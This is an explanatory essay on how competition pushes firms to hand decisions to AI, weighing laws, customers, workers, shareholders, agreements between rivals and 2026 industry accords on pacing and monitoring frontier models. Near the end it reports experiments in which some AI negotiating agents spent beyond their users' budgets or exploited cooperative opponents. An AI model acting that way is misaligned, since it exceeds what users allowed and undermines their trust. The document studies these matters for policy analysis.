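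Reviewers may also defer to software when no profit-seeking employer pushes them to. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Many lacked the time to look closely or feared that their supervisors would question a change. A very accurate program would seldom need correcting, so the low figure alone does not prove that clerks failed to think. However, this program worked from a short questionnaire. Poland abandoned it after the country's constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

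In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green warns that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt flawed software and someone to blame when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to show that human oversight works for a particular system before using it.

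Kulveit and colleagues see a general problem behind such cases. Rules that limit AI often sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Companies may delegate authority to AI regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. In the two-bank game, a bank that evades the rule gains 20 points if its rival obeys, and it would gain 40 if better AI doubled the advantage. As AI improved, a regulator would have to make fines and inspections stricter every few years to keep deterring evasion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

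The rule is easier to evade because outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer exercised judgement. LaCroix uses the economic term non-verifiability for cases where a third party, such as a court, cannot confirm what happened even if the people involved could observe it. A bank may know that its officers click "approve" without reading, but its records show only that a person approved each loan.

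Lawmakers and courts can narrow this gap. Under California's privacy regulations, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a lender cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding a signature. Regulators could also test whether reviewers are paying attention rather than just signing, by slipping applications with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, though such tests cost money.

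New York City's law on hiring software shows how employers can avoid a weakly enforced rule. Since 2023 it has required them to publish a bias audit of any tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an employer that describes its recruiters as the real decision makers can conclude that it does not have to publish an audit.

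### Relying on the state

Even a well-enforced law leaves people dependent on the state that enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If people use the state to correct an economy that no longer needs them, their influence depends more on the state serving them, and the state has its own incentives to replace people with AI. Companies can also use their wealth to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

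States have restrained profitable practices before, including in competitive industries. In the early nineteenth century, British cotton mills employed young children for 12 hours a day or more. Parliament passed laws against this in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement largely to local magistrates, and mill owners mostly ignored the laws. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and appointed four inspectors with the power to enter mills.

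Owners and parents lied about children's ages, and inspectors could not easily disprove them until Britain began registering births nationally in 1837. That year the economist Nassau Senior argued that mills made their entire net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. Parliament nevertheless limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day in 1847. Some owners evaded the limit by having workers come and go in relays, which made hours hard to check. Parliament closed this gap in the early 1850s, and the cotton industry kept growing.

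John Fielden, who sponsored the Ten Hours Bill in 1847, was one of the largest mill owners. He could shorten his workers' day without losing much ground to rivals only if they had to do the same, just as a bank owner who values loan officers cannot afford to be the only one who keeps them. Mill owners found ways around the law, but Parliament changed it each time, so evasion need not defeat a rule.

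How much the law achieved is disputed. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that new machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour. If so, the law worked partly because the economy was moving in the same direction. A law requiring lenders to keep loan officers would go against economic pressure, and obeying it would cost more as AI improved.

Human approval is also harder to inspect than child labour. An inspector could see a child at a machine, but an officer who reads a loan file looks much the same as one who only opens it. Britain in the 1840s also needed its mill workers. Few could vote, but they could strike and riot, and their labour supported the country's leading export industry. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will lose such reasons to protect people. Timing matters because laws and inspectorates are easier to establish while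 the state still depends on its citizens, and reform can be slow. Britain took 45 years to get from its first factory law to the ten-hour day.

British mills also led the world, so foreign rivals were a limited threat. A government that fears falling behind another state has more reason to exempt itself from its own law, and it cannot bind its rivals without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, but it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

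## Customers, workers and owners: changing what competitors choose

Even without a law requiring every bank to keep its loan officers, customers, employees and owners could make it profitable to do so. If enough borrowers choose a bank where a person approves their loan, if good staff prefer to work there, or if investors accept a lower return from it, that bank gains from keeping people in charge and its rivals have a reason to copy it. AI systems that represent people's values might help, because most borrowers, employees and small shareholders have no easy way to tell a bank what they want. In the two-bank game, customers changed the outcome once they moved more than 10 points of revenue.

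### Competition and a firm's standards

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) prove that under certain conditions stronger competition does not make suppliers behave worse, even though suppliers lose customers by behaving well. Many people doubt that a firm can act on its values in a competitive market. Dewatripont and Tirole call one version of this doubt "replacement logic": if one supplier refuses to do something unethical, another will do it, so the refusal only loses customers. Firms that sell weapons to dictators and doctors who overprescribe opioids reason this way.

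Suppose a bank spends £50 to handle a loan and another £30 if an officer approves it. Borrowers do not care who decides, but the owners value a person's approval at £35 a loan. The table shows what happens as competition pushes down the bank's income from each loan.

| Income per loan | Profit with officer | Profit without officer | Profit plus owners' £35, with officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | £40 | £70 | £75 |
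| £85 | £5 | £35 | £40 |
| £60 | −£20 | £10 | £15 |

In each row, the owners are £5 better off with the officer, because they value the approval at £35 and it costs £30. Dewatripont and Tirole explain the general result through two opposite effects. When customers prefer the less ethical firm, stronger competition makes ethical behaviour cost more customers. But it also lowers the profit on each customer, so a firm loses less when a customer leaves. If a firm can adjust its prices and the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to its sales, the two effects cancel exactly. The firm then picks the standard a at which

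αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the benefit to society of a slightly higher standard, multiplied by the weight α that the owners give it. The right side contains the extra cost of producing each unit and the extra burden on the customer. Neither the number of rivals nor the ease of switching appears in the equation.

The two-bank game had a different result because its banks split a fixed sum and could not change their prices. If banks can set their own prices, one that keeps its officers can offer borrowers a lower interest rate to make up for the wait.

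Staff who accept lower pay at an ethical firm, and investors who accept a lower return, reduce its costs, and customers who value its standard pay more. The standard is worth keeping if the total that all these people would give up exceeds its cost. If an officer's approval costs £30, and owners would give up £10 for it, staff £5, investors £5 and borrowers £15, the total is £35 and the bank should keep the officer. If the bank does not know about the borrowers' £15, it will delegate the approval to AI, but an AI system that told the bank about the £15 could reverse that decision.

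The result fails in the last row of the table, where the owners would accept a loss of £20 a loan for something they value at £35, but the bank would run out of money. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that when competition is intense, very ethical firms and non-profit organisations end up copying the others. They would protect such organisations from profit-seeking rivals instead of weakening competition generally. This exception matters for delegation because, as AI makes decisions cheaper, competition can push prices towards the costs of the banks that delegate, and more of the banks that keep officers will lose money on each loan.

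The result also fails when prices are fixed. If a regulator sets the fee for a medical scan, hospitals can compete only on service. More competition then raises standards if patients value the ethical choice and lowers them if patients prefer the unethical one. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll wanted a human as well as an AI to read their scan, so competition between hospitals with fixed fees might protect human review.

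*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) replies that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, and that competition helps less ethical suppliers drive out highly ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that competition threatens firms that would otherwise make a loss, so the two sides disagree partly about how common such firms are.

Competition might also change what people value, although Dewatripont and Tirole assume that it does not. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money if they let a laboratory mouse die. When people decided alone, 46% took €10. When a seller bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, 72% of sellers let the mouse die for €10 or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) reports that sellers asked for only €5 in a market with many buyers and sellers, and that trading credit at a local shop had no comparable effect.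 The lower price does not necessarily mean that anyone's values changed, because in a market with many sellers, those who care least about the mouse set the price. Legal Planet also objected that the conclusion that markets erode morals was too broad, because it implied a lasting effect.

Later experiments gave conflicting results, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests, then randomly selected 45 designs and ran them online with 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie about it. Some earned a bonus if they reported more than a rival.

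On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with a Cohen's d of about −0.086. The typical participant who competed behaved about as morally as someone at the 47th percentile of those who did not. Results varied a great deal between designs, and competition clearly reduced moral behaviour in four and clearly increased it in one. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher in quality showed no clear effect. The participants were strangers who took part once, so the experiment cannot show what years of competition do to a manager.

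These results weaken the claim that competition corrupts people. The argument about delegation does not depend on that claim, because a bank's owners can keep all their values and still lose customers to a rival.

### What customers would have to do

Customers would have to choose firms that keep people in charge and put up with higher prices or longer waits. Some evidence from car makers suggests that competition can then work in their favour. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, start from the idea that two firms with identical cars can compete only on price, which leaves them little profit. A firm with a cleaner car escapes this competition if buyers care about pollution. In their model, the chance that a firm develops a cleaner car is

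z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ))

where Δ is the strength of competition, κ the cost of research, γ how much cleaner the new car is, and δ how much buyers care. If buyers do not care at all, δ is zero and so is z, however strong the competition. Suppose κ is 1 and the new car pollutes half as much. Raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 then adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of innovation if δ is 0.1, but 15 points if δ is 0.5.

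Aghion and colleagues tested this on the patents of 7,060 firms, using surveys of environmental attitudes in 25 countries. They compared 1998–2002 with 2008–2012 and counted a country's attitudes more heavily for firms that had filed more of their patents there. A typical difference between firms (one standard deviation) in exposure to greener attitudes was associated with 16% faster growth in clean patents than in dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the figure was 20%. Competition alone had no significant effect. Plausible shifts toward greener attitudes and stronger competition would together raise clean innovation as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices.

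Customers' values influenced what firms did, but fuel prices influenced it more. The share of clean patents rose by 35 percentage points over the period, and Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of those points to the doubling of fuel prices, which include taxes. Changes in attitudes and competition together reduced the share by about one point, partly because environmental concern had fallen in most of these countries.

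Human approval also differs from a cleaner car because research can make clean cars cheaper, while a loan officer's time becomes more expensive relative to AI as AI improves. The closest equivalent to clean-car research would be software that helps one officer examine more loans properly. A bank would have a reason to develop it if its borrowers wanted a person's judgement.

In experiments, some buyers will pay more for responsible products. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created a laboratory market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed people outside the market. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland kept choosing the more expensive product that avoided the harm, and it sold at a higher price. An earlier version by Bartling and Weber (2013) found that this generally held when more sellers competed and when buyers had limited information.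 FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records a successful replication in 2019. In it, people were almost as willing to avoid harm spread over many victims as harm to a few, which is relevant because the loss of human influence would also be spread thinly over many people. But buyers in these experiments can easily see the harm, while few borrowers would connect a cheaper loan with a general loss of human influence.

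**Seeing who decided.** Borrowers can compare interest rates in minutes, but cannot easily find out whether an officer read their application. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, show that Dewatripont and Tirole's result fails when customers know only the average standard of an industry. A bank that raises its own standard then improves the reputation of all banks, and gets only a fraction of the reward. In their version of the equation, the customers' term shrinks with the number of firms, n:

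αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(ā)/n

where ā is the industry's average standard. Suppose borrowers would pay £40 more for a loan that an officer has approved, and the approval costs £30. If borrowers could tell the banks apart, every bank would keep its officers. If they see only the average, a bank that adds an officer gets back £20 when there are two banks and £4 when there are ten, so it delegates. The effect runs the other way when customers dislike the ethical choice, for example because they want a loan without awkward questions. More competition then improves standards, because a careless bank gains less from a reputation that it shares with all the others.

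A firm's own claims may not solve the problem. Nationwide, a customer-owned British building society, advertised that it was keeping branches open while banks closed theirs. In 2024 the advertising regulator banned the advertisements because they gave the impression that Nationwide had not recently closed branches, when it had. Baland and Ferroni mention labels, such as those for fair trade, as one remedy. A label for human approval would need inspectors who could tell whether a person had reviewed a decision or just clicked to approve it.

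A personal AI agent that shops for its user could do part of this work. It could question every bank about its procedures and exchange findings with other borrowers' agents. If a bank approved thousands of applications within a second, the agent could infer that nobody had read them. But it could not detect reviewers who took longer and still didn't read the applications, so it would still depend on audits.

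Such agents could also make things worse for careful banks. If every borrower's agent compared every interest rate, borrowers would switch more readily, and competition would push rates closer to the costs of the banks that delegate.

**Sharing the cost.** Suppose each officer-approved loan costs the borrower £30 more but brings £100 of benefits, spread evenly across a country of a million borrowers, because officers keep their skills and can still correct the software. If every borrower chose an officer, each would pay £30 and gain £100. A borrower who is the only one to do so pays £30 and gets back a hundredth of a penny. Choosing an officer when others don't makes sense only for someone who values other people's welfare at least 30% as much as their own.

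In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) model boycotts of polluting firms. They find that if even the most concerned consumers are unwilling to pay most of the cost of a clean-up themselves, nobody boycotts and no firm changes. When a boycott does start, the boycotted goods become cheaper and other people buy more of them, which weakens its effect. In one numerical example, a boycott by 20% of consumers leads only 12% of firms to change.

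Boycotts do sometimes succeed. In a study of 90 boycotts that Broccardo and colleagues cite, 24 at least partly achieved their aims. Other research suggests that boycotts work mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media, and less by reducing its sales. A bank that quietly stops having officers read applications is less newsworthy than a company that pollutes a river.

Boycotters also have trouble committing to their threat. Once it has persuaded a firm to change, each of them is tempted to go back to the cheaper product, and if the firm expects this, it will ignore the threat. Personal agents could help. An agent could promise to move its user's account to a bank with human loan officers if 100,000 others do the same, and keep the promise when a cheaper offer arrives. But someone who does not care whether a person or an AI approves loans would have no reason to join, and an agent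 that represented them perfectly would stay out. Better representation therefore helps people who already care to act together, but it does not make more people care.

People also need money to act on their values. Bartling, Valero and Weber gave buyers in a laboratory market different incomes and found that higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases. If AI reduces wages, fewer people may therefore pay extra for a person's judgement, even if as many still want it.

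### What workers would have to do

Workers can accept lower pay at a firm that keeps people in charge, refuse to work for one that does not, or strike. Broccardo and colleagues expect refusing to work for certain firms to operate much like a consumer boycott, and to succeed more often when the workers are highly qualified and scarce. They cite evidence that employees of socially responsible firms earn less, which fits the idea that some people give up pay for their values.

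Refusing to work for a company is most effective when it is a dominant employer. Suppose one company employs nearly all the specialists in some field, and many of them refuse to work for it unless it changes a practice. The company must either hire from a much smaller group or pay for the change. If enough specialists refuse, it changes the practice, and they lose nothing. By contrast, a bank that competes with many others for staff may hire people who do not mind the practice.

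Google's employees had this kind of leverage in 2018, when thousands protested against the company's work on the American military's Maven software and some resigned. Their pressure led Google not to renew the contract, but Palantir took over the work, as replacement logic predicts.

Hollywood's screenwriters did better because their union negotiated with all the major studios at once. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI, and agreed that AI-generated text would not count as a writer's work in deciding credits and pay. No studio that signed could undercut the others by breaking these rules. The studios also still needed writers. If AI had been able to write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the strike would have cost them far less.

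Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose this leverage as AI improves. For example, a harmful industry that now struggles to recruit could use competent AI workers instead. Loan officers are in an especially weak position, because a bank with a reliable AI system could keep lending through a strike that would once have stopped it, and learn that it does not need them. The engineers who maintain the system have more leverage, as long as AI cannot do their work too.

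Personal agents could help workers find out how employers make decisions, agree on common demands and negotiate, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that better bargaining reduces excess automation without ending it. No agent can make an employer need its user's labour. A worker's agent would therefore do the most good by helping to win industry-wide contracts soon, while employers still lose money when people refuse to work. Such contracts usually last only a few years, and the union has to renew them with whatever bargaining power it has left.

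### What owners would have to do

Investors who disapprove of a company can sell their shares or vote to change it. Broccardo and colleagues argue that voting works much better. Their example is a choice the chemical company DuPont faced in 1984, when it could have avoided about $350 million of harm from pollution for $19 million. Consider a shareholder whose part of that cost would be 19 cents. If the vote passes, the shareholder loses 19 cents and society gains $331 million, so even someone who gives other people's welfare a tiny weight votes yes. In symbols, with harm h, cost d and a weight λ on the welfare of others, a shareholder with a very small stake votes for the change whenever

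λ(h − d) > 0

so it is enough that a majority care slightly and that the harm exceeds the cost.

Selling shares achieves less, because someone who does not care about pollution buys them. The price falls a little, which gives managers only a weak reason to change. If all firms faced DuPont's choice, selling would make sense only for an investor willing to give up the same 19 cents for a social gain of just $4.70. In practice, investors who sold their shares in protest against apartheid had no detectable effect on the share prices of South African companies.

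Shareholders' votes have had some effect on pollution. A study of individual plants found that companies cut their toxic releases after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority in the United States rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021, but support has since dropped sharply. Some proposals have been about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, used its investment funds' shares in Apple to propose that the company report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal won about 37% of the vote, which is high for one that management opposes but not enough to pass.

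The two-bank game shows another advantage of votes. An owner of one bank delegates to take 20 points from the other, but many people hold shares in both banks through pension or index funds. Someone with equal stakes in both neither gains nor loses when a customer moves between them, because total revenue stays at 100. This owner would vote to keep loan officers at both banks as long as v is above zero, which removes the dilemma without any agreement between the banks.

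Shared ownership also helps in Baland and Ferroni's model, because a bank that improves the industry's reputation then benefits from its rivals' higher profits too. If each of the ten banks in the example gave its rivals' profits half the weight of its own, its reward for an officer's approval would rise from £4 to £22.

There are limits to what such owners can do. They also gain if their banks compete less on price, so competition authorities have reason to watch them. They save on salaries when both banks delegate, and may prefer that outcome if the savings exceed v. They can't control a bank that belongs to a family or a foreign government, or one whose founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

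A buyer can also undo the shareholders' decision. Suppose a bank is worth £90 a share with its loan officers and £100 without them. An outsider offers £95 a share and says anyone who refuses will get £92 if the offer succeeds. A small shareholder who wants to keep the officers will still sell, since one refusal is very unlikely to stop the takeover and would cost £3 a share. Everyone reasons this way, so the buyer gets the bank, dismisses the officers and gains £5 a share. American companies now have legal defences that make such a takeover difficult if most shareholders oppose it.

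### AI that votes for shareholders

Most people own shares through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. A fund that holds 500 companies votes on several thousand proposals a year, and its investors will not read them. Broccardo and colleagues describe three ways a fund can pass on investors' wishes: it can ask them before a vote, let them vote themselves, or advertise how it votes so that they can choose a fund they agree with. By about 2021, the investment firm Betterment had begun asking investors in one fund which disputes it should take up, and BlackRock, the largest asset manager, had begun letting some clients vote.

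An AI agent could read each proposal, compare it with what its user has said about human control, and cast the vote. This is probably where better representation could do most without a law. In the voting model, slight concern among a majority is enough, but few people spend hours on a vote because of a slight concern. With an agent, voting would take them almost no time or effort. Agents could also agree with one another to reject a takeover bid, which their users could not easily do without them.

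In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said that it would stop using outside advisers on shareholder votes and rely partly on its own AI system. Such a system can help a fund manager analyse thousands of meetings, but it serves the manager's view of clients' interests. Broccardo and colleagues point out that if a manager's legal duty to clients is interpreted as covering only their financial interests, the manager cannot act on their other values. A bank's proposal to keep its loan officers would then lose the vote even if clients had clearly asked for it.

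Faithful agents might also vote to delegate decisions to AI. DuPont's shareholders could compare two sums of money, but nobody can say how much harm a bank does when its software approves loans. Each bank adds a tiny and uncertain amount to the general loss of human influence, while the savings appear in its accounts. An agent that estimated the harm at less than the cost of loan officers would vote against using them, even for a user who cared a great deal about other people. If the user valued human approval of loans for its own sake, the agent would need to know that and weigh it correctly against the user's pension.

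Shareholders' votes also depend on how many shares they own, and the richest tenth of American households own the great majority of shares. Most other households depend on wages and have small stakes, often in a pension. If they lose their jobs to AI, some will sell their shares to pay for food and rent, and their agents will have fewer votes to cast.

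## Agreements between competitors to keep people in charge

In the two-bank game, each bank's owners get 60 points if both banks keep their loan officers and 50 if neither does, so both owners prefer that both banks keep them. Each bank needs only assurance that the other will keep its officers too. An agreement can provide this, so it is the most direct remedy when every competitor would prefer that everyone keep people in charge. It does not help when one competitor wants the race, for example because it has what Carlsmith calls a "locust-like" value system.

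An agreement between competitors to keep people in charge has a good chance of working if each party prefers it to open competition, can find out whether the others comply, and loses something by breaking it. Having few parties also helps. If each party has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two parties and about 60% with ten.

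### How long-term rivals can keep an agreement

The banks in the worked model chose only once, so neither could respond to what the other did. Suppose instead they choose every year, and each promises to keep its loan officers until the other delegates, and then to delegate for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is credible because a bank whose rival has delegated gets 50 points by delegating too and 40 by keeping its officers.

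A bank that keeps the agreement gets 60 points every year. A bank that breaks it gets 70 in the first year and 50 in every later year, so it gains 10 points (g − v) once and loses 10 points (v) every year afterwards.

Let δ be the weight that a bank gives to next year's points compared with this year's. At a weight of 0.9, 10 points next year are worth 9 points now. Points two years away have a weight of δ², points three years away δ³, and so on, and all these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). The agreement holds if the gain is no larger than the weighted losses:

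g − v ≤ v × δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to

δ ≥ (g − v)/g

With g at 20 and v at 10, the weight must be at least 0.5. Most firms would easily meet this condition, since a 10% annual interest rate gives a weight of about 0.91. The weight is lower if the bank might not survive the year or if its managers expect to leave soon.

The calculation assumes that a bank notices a breach after one year. If it takes T years, the cheating bank collects its gain for longer, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ (g − v)/g. The table shows how the lowest sufficient weight changes with T.

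| Case | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| Original game | 0.50 |
| Managers believe that v is 4 | 0.80 |
| Managers learn that v is 16 | 0.20 |
| Better AI raises g to 40 | 0.75 |
| Banks notice a breach after three months | 0.06 |
| Banks notice a breach after five years | 0.87 |

More accurate knowledge of people's values helps more in this game than in the one-round version, where a correction mattered only if it moved v past g. With repeated play, every increase in v makes the agreement easier to keep. Each bank must also know something about its rival's owners, because a bank whose owners put no value on human approval will break the agreement as soon as it can. A report from an AI system that both banks trusted would help them learn this, but it could also end the agreement, for example by showing that v was 2, because keeping the agreement would then require a weight of 0.9.

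The agreement may become harder for the banks to keep over time, because better AI raises g and growing trust in it lowers v. At a g of 40 and a v of 5, the weight needed is about 0.88.

An agreement is much harder to keep if cheating gives a lasting lead. Suppose the cheating bank permanently keeps half of the 20 points it wins in the first year. After its rival retaliates, it gets 60 points a year, the same as under the agreement, and it has also gained 10 extra points in the first year. No weight on the future is then high enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile. Firms that develop AI and states that fear a military rival may believe they are in this position, even if banks are not.

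Repeated play also does not guarantee an agreement. If each bank expects the other to delegate, both will keep delegating every year, however much they care about the future.

### AI delegates as negotiators

The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI delegates that can "advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and keep pace with the competition that is replacing people. They do not describe how these delegates would work. They also call for better tools for bargaining and cooperation.

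Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people can settle the harm they do each other by bargaining, as long as their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a bank saves £30 a loan by dropping human approval, and this costs the people affected £35 in total. If they paid the bank £32 a loan to keep human approval, both sides would be better off. Today this cannot happen, because thousands of people would have to find each other and negotiate over a few pence each. Personal AI agents could handle the search and negotiation at almost no cost.

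Even when bargaining is easy, three problems remain. First, someone has to decide whether borrowers have a right to a person's decision. If they do, the bank must pay them to give it up. Otherwise the borrowers, including those who have lost their wages to AI, must pay the bank to keep its loan officers. Second, each agent may leave the paying to others, since its user benefits from the officers whether or not that user pays. Third, each agent has a reason to hide how much its user would pay. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can achieve every worthwhile deal. Better representation does not remove this problem, because a perfectly faithful agent keeps its user's secrets.

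Agents can also create new costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making contracts, but warn that agents may congest a market by flooding it with offers, and that sellers may make prices harder to compare.

Software could help the banks commit, however. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other before acting. Each bank could submit a program with the rule "keep the loan officers if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise delegate". If both do so, each gets 60 points. A bank that submits any other program gets at most 50, because its rival delegates. The agreement therefore holds even if the game is played only once. But each bank must be sure that the program it has read is the one that runs its rival's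 lending, and that nobody can overrule it afterwards.

Experiments with agents that bargain for people have mostly been about prices. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Some employees had a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less, and the average price was about $20. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

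Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found, in *The Automated but Risky Game*, that some agents spent more than their user's budget or accepted unreasonable terms, and that some models get their users much better deals than others. If models differed in the same way when negotiating a deal about human control, the bank or state with the best model would get the best terms, such as wider exemptions, and the other side might not realise it.

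Negotiating skill involves more than taking a larger share from the other side. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents, which did things like ask questions and express gratitude, did better overall, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share for themselves.

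Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) come closer to testing whether agents keep agreements. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, they entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and two players who cheat get 1 each. By the same reasoning as for the banks, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Google's models cooperated much less when matches were likely to end soon, and exploited opponents who went on cooperating. OpenAI's models cooperated almost regardless, and so scored badly against hostile opponents. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving.

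If a bank wanted its agent to keep an agreement and respond when the other side broke it, some of these models would be too trusting and others too quick to cheat. Developers have since replaced the models, and a game played for a few points is weak evidence of how models would negotiate over lending or weapons. Still, the experiments suggest that an agent's behavior depends on its developer as well as on the values of the person it represents.

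### What AI companies agreed in 2026

The AI companies' main effort at cooperation in 2026 concerned the speed of development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide. Such an agreement affects how soon stronger AI exists but not which decisions people hand to the AI they already have, so two banks could delegate all their lending while every AI company kept to a strict pacing deal. Pacing would help the banks only indirectly. If g stayed at 20 for some years instead of rising to 40, an agreement between them would be easier to keep, and lawmakers would have more time.

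In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people had signed by September. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate one.

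In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The evaluators address the problem of checking compliance, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whatever its rivals did. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

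On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

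The accord has some of what an agreement needs, with few parties and some provision for checking, but it has no penalty and leaves out Chinese developers. Its controls cover dangerous capabilities and models that break into computer systems, and do not require a person to approve any particular kind of decision.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. One of its five principles comes close to an agreement about human decisions. It would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. This would temporarily keep the newest AI out of one kind of work, but it would not require people to make any of the decisions in that work.

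Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on AI capabilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in a race where American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

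The delay may cost Anthropic a good deal and still change little for the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. The group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods matter more:

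| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland notes that the uncertainty is large.

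Amodei also relies on influencing rivals without an agreement. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practices. This resembles the bank that attracts good staff by keeping people in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to compete at the frontier to have this influence, and that doing so also pushes its rivals to race.

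The leaders of these companies have said they want people to stay in control. In late November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a dispute over whether people should eventually cede some decisions to very capable AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Amodei of Anthropic rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

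So three rival companies have publicly stated the shared interest that an agreement needs. But they were talking about who governs society, which Castro distinguishes from whether people should let machines take over more of the work and decisions that people handle now. The companies sell the systems that would take over that work and those decisions.

### Antitrust law

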